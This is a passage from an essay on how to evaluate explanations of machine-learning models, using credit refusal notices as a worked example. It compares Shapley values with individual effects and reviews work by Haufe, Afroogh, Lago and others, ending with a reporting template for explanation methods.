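The short history adds nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before the high utilisation, and 4 in the half where it comes after, so its average is 2. Utilisation also averages 2. The Shapley values add up to 9.5, the whole difference between the applicant and the reference, whereas the last column includes the joint effect twice.

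If the notice has room for two reasons, it will list late payments and inquiries. Suppose the utilisation figure was a clerical error. Correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the notice doesn't mention it, so the applicant may not know to check it. If her log-odds were 3.5 above the bank's limit, that correction alone would have got her the loan.

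Listing the two factors with the largest individual effects doesn't solve the problem, because correcting both would help an applicant no more than correcting one. The next table compares three possible notices.

| Notice | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of individual effects | Drop if she corrects both | Increase if only these two are adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** |
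| Short history and utilisation | 4 | **8** | 4 | 4 |
| Late payments and utilisation | 5 | 7 | **7** | 3 |

Each notice is the best by at least one standard. (Replacing utilisation with short history in the third notice gives the same results.) If the applicant were 6 above the limit, only the third notice would list enough for her to qualify. The last two columns correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so the conflict over Ana's approval also arises here, in a legal document. Every factor in all three notices counted against the applicant, so all three would pass a check that the network used the listed factors.

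In this case the bank can easily avoid the conflict by listing all four reasons, since the official interpretation discourages only longer lists. The conflict would return if the network used twenty factors and six of them mattered.

The result also depends on how the bank groups its data. Nair and colleagues combine related features into factors, and one factor may include several measures of credit history. If the bank put history and utilisation in the same factor, that factor would have a Shapley value of 4 and rank first. The applicant would then learn that her credit history was the main problem, but not that she should check the utilisation figure.

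### What the purpose settles

Shanklin and colleagues consider three kinds of reason for choosing a measure: what the explanation is supposed to explain, what the rules require, and what the explanation is meant to achieve. For credit notices, all three favour a reference profile close to the bank's cutoff for approval. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving her. The first official method compares her with people who only just passed. One aim of the notice is to teach applicants where they fell short.

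The choice of reference can change the main reason. Suppose each extra $1,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.05 and each missed payment raises them by 1. An applicant earns $45,000 and has missed two payments. Compared with someone just above the limit who earns $50,000 and has missed none, her income contributes 0.25 and her missed payments contribute 2. Compared with a borrower who earns $100,000 and has missed none, her income contributes 2.75 and becomes the main reason. From the second comparison, she would conclude that she needs a much higher salary, when in fact she needs to pay on time.

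Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference near the limit, but their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The law doesn't forbid this outright, and its second official method compares the applicant with everyone who applied rather than with those who barely passed. The case for a reference near the limit therefore depends more on the notice's purpose than on the regulation.

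The purpose doesn't determine how to treat factors that matter only together. Dividing the 4 between them avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the outcome. If the notice is mainly for finding errors, it makes sense to list the factor that would help most if corrected. But suppose the network adds a penalty of 4 if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither, although each would get a Shapley value of 2.

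The official methods don't help here, because they rely on each factor having its own score, as it does on a traditional scorecard. The requirement to list every principal reason doesn't help either, because the dispute is about which reasons are principal. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open, and they leave for future work how to assess the network's responses and how to combine them.

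The bank could still reduce the harm by calculating both Shapley values and individual effects. Where they produce different lists, it could include the leading factors from each, since there is space for up to four reasons. The bank can check its own refusals to see how often the lists differ.

### Many precise definitions

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue for mathematical definitions. They say that researchers usually invent a method first and look for uses afterwards, so nobody has stated what a correct answer would be. LIME, for example, has a procedure for finding important features but no separate definition of importance to test it against.

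Their main example is a feature that improves predictions without being related to the outcome, which they call a suppressor. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age, but normal blood pressure increases with age. A patient's reading is 130, of which 120 is normal for her age and 10 is due to the disease. A good model uses her age to estimate the normal level, subtracts it from the reading, and returns 10. Deleting age makes the model's predictions worse, so an attribution that gives age high importance will score well on a deletion test. A doctor who reads that attribution may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

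Haufe and colleagues therefore propose that, for many common purposes, an attribution must mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They report that LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods can violate this condition. Readable models have a similar problem, because a reader who sees the weight on age in a linear formula cannot tell what it means without knowing how age and blood pressure are related. This limits Rudin's advice to use models that people can read directly.

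The condition suits a doctor who wants to learn about the disease, but not someone who wants to predict the model's output. If a clerk enters the wrong age, so that the normal level becomes 125, the model returns 5 instead of 10. An explanation that left out age would not show this. But if the patient really grows older, her reading and her normal level rise together and the output stays at 10. The same distinction applies to credit notices. To help an applicant find an error in her record, the bank should change one entry and hold the rest fixed. To help her improve her finances, it should also consider which other entries would change with that one.

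Haufe and colleagues argue against a single definition of a good explanation because users have different needs. In their examples, a regulator asks whether a hiring model is unduly affected by sex or race, a doctor asks whether a model relies on medically irrelevant features, and a developer wants to remove features that a model doesn't use. No single explanation meets all three needs. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to ask users what they need, turn each need into a formal requirement, and test explanation methods on artificial data where the correct explanation is known. They admit that nobody can formally prove that a requirement captures what users meant, and recommend that people from several disciplines agree on it.

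This seems the best proposal for a narrow question, such as which single correction would most reduce an applicant's predicted risk. It seems less promising for a question like whether a customer understands why she was refused, because researchers would have to agree on what counts as understanding before they could write a formula.

### Verifying the model instead

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that better definitions will solve the field's problems. They observe that researchers disagree about whom explanations are for, what explanations should achieve and how to measure success. They offer a glossary for their own paper but decline to propose universal definitions. Haufe is one of the paper's many authors, so the two positions are perhaps less opposed than they look.

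Like Rudin, they argue that a surrogate can't completely match a real black box, and conclude that any surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts check a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. People could then rely on the model because of its record, as patients rely on many drugs, without claiming to understand how it works.

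This is sound advice for deciding whether to keep using the network. The bank should compare the network's predictions with actual repayments no matter how good the explanations are. But accurate predictions don't tell Ben why the bank refused him, and the law entitles him to reasons. "Unknown" is also too pessimistic, since the bank can measure how often a surrogate agrees with the network on a specified set of applicants. Afroogh and colleagues criticize explanations meant to give users justified trust and a way to contest decisions, but accept that the same tools can be useful for debugging.

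### Separate scores or a single one

Dembinsky and colleagues' more modest catalogue groups similar measures but keeps the qualities separate, so an evaluator can see that an explanation is faithful but long, or short but unstable. But a developer with 41 groups of measures to choose from can report only those with favourable results. Haufe and colleagues warn of the same problem with measures of faithfulness. Developers can prevent this by naming the measure, and their reason for choosing it, before they see any results.

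A single score would be harder to manipulate if everyone had to use the same one. Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, proposes a score for explanations of individual predictions:

overall score = ½ (*W*₁ × *F* + *W*₂ × *S*)

Here *F* is a fidelity score, and *S* is higher for explanations that are short and available for most inputs. Both have a maximum of 100. The user chooses the weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, which, like the penalty λ for each extra rule, can change which explanation scores highest. The formula therefore produces one number only after the user has decided how much each quality matters, and people disagree about that decision.

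Moustafa's fidelity score also measures something different from surrogate fidelity. It compares the features in an explanation with the rules that generated an artificial dataset, not with the features the trained model uses. If the model learned the wrong features, an explanation that correctly reported them would get a low score. The benchmark is useful for testing whether explanations recover the rules behind the data, but a low score could mean either that the explanation is inaccurate or that it accurately describes a bad model.

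### Judging by performance on the task

The remaining proposal is to test whether an explanation helps people do their work. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, includes this test in a framework for medical devices. Doctors would do a task with and without the explanation, and it would count as useful if they performed better or finished sooner with it.

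Task performance is the right test of whether a hospital should display the explanation, but a poor test of faithfulness, since a heatmap made without the network can help people as much as one that describes the network. Haufe and colleagues add that a growing number of studies find no link between providing explanations and how well people and AI perform together. In such cases, we can't use task performance to tell which of two explanations is more accurate.

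Lago and colleagues test explanations for three other qualities, in a fixed order, before testing usefulness. The explanation should change little when the input changes slightly (consistency), match what experts would point to (plausibility), and reflect how the model works (fidelity). Only explanations that pass all three go on to tests with doctors, which saves the doctors' time.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three tests on 150 artificial breast X-rays, half of which contained a lesion. The model's task was to find the lesion, and two methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, produced heatmaps to explain its output. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better and were more faithful than Eigen CAM's. Both methods' heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy remained stable. They did not test usefulness.

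Testing plausibility before fidelity can hide a model's flaws. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed model that identifies sick patients from information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the background is faithful to this model but implausible. Under their procedure, an evaluator would reject the heatmap as implausible before testing its fidelity, and so discard the explanation that exposes the flaw. Evaluators should therefore test the fidelity of an implausible explanation before rejecting it.

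### What official standards say

Official documents give general requirements and leave the measurement to the evaluator. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles: a system should give reasons for its output, users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The third principle is close to faithfulness, but NIST did not set a passing score for it. The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches for explainability.

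Haufe and colleagues make a similar criticism of guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and of a preliminary standard from DIN, the German standards institute. They find them all too abstract to guide a developer in using explanations in a particular case. They also quote the EU's AI Act, which requires, again without a number, that the people deploying high-risk systems be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

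A universal fidelity threshold would be hard to defend. A fidelity of 95% might be ample for a teaching example but too low for an audit in which the missing 5% includes most of the refused applicants. For this reason, Lago and colleagues set no thresholds and say that developers must define and justify them separately for each application.

### A short reporting template

Lago and colleagues recommend publishing a card with every explanation method. The card describes the method, its intended use, its limitations and how the developers validated it, and then reports the scores. The template below adapts their card and adds a line for the claim, since Shanklin and colleagues' work shows that a faithfulness score means little without a claim. The bank's entries are invented.

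| Field | What to state | Example: the bank's refusal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Method | name, software, and whether it explains the whole model or one prediction | Shapley values for 12 factors, one prediction |
| Use | who will read the explanation and what they will do with it | refused applicants, to check their records for errors |
| Claim | what the explanation says about the model, in one sentence | "Correcting one of these four entries would lower your predicted risk more than correcting any other entry." |
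| Comparison | the inputs tested and how the evaluator changed them | 2,000 refused applicants; each factor reset in turn to its average among people who just passed |
| Faithfulness | the measure, why it fits the claim, and the result with its uncertainty | share of notices for which the claim is true: 91% (95% range 90% to 92%) |
| Groups | the result for the worst-served group | 84% for rural applicants |
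| Stability | how often the explanation changes when the evaluator repeats it | the first reason changes in 2% of repeat runs |
| Comprehension | a test with intended readers | 48 of 60 customers identified the entries to check |
| Usefulness | performance on the real task, with and without the explanation | customers found 35 of 50 planted errors with the notice and 20 of 50 without it |
| Threshold | the minimum result, set before testing, and the reason for it | 90% in every group, because a wrong notice can hide an error; rural applicants fall short |
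| Limits | known failures and unsuitable uses | can miss factors that matter only together; not evidence that the network is fair |
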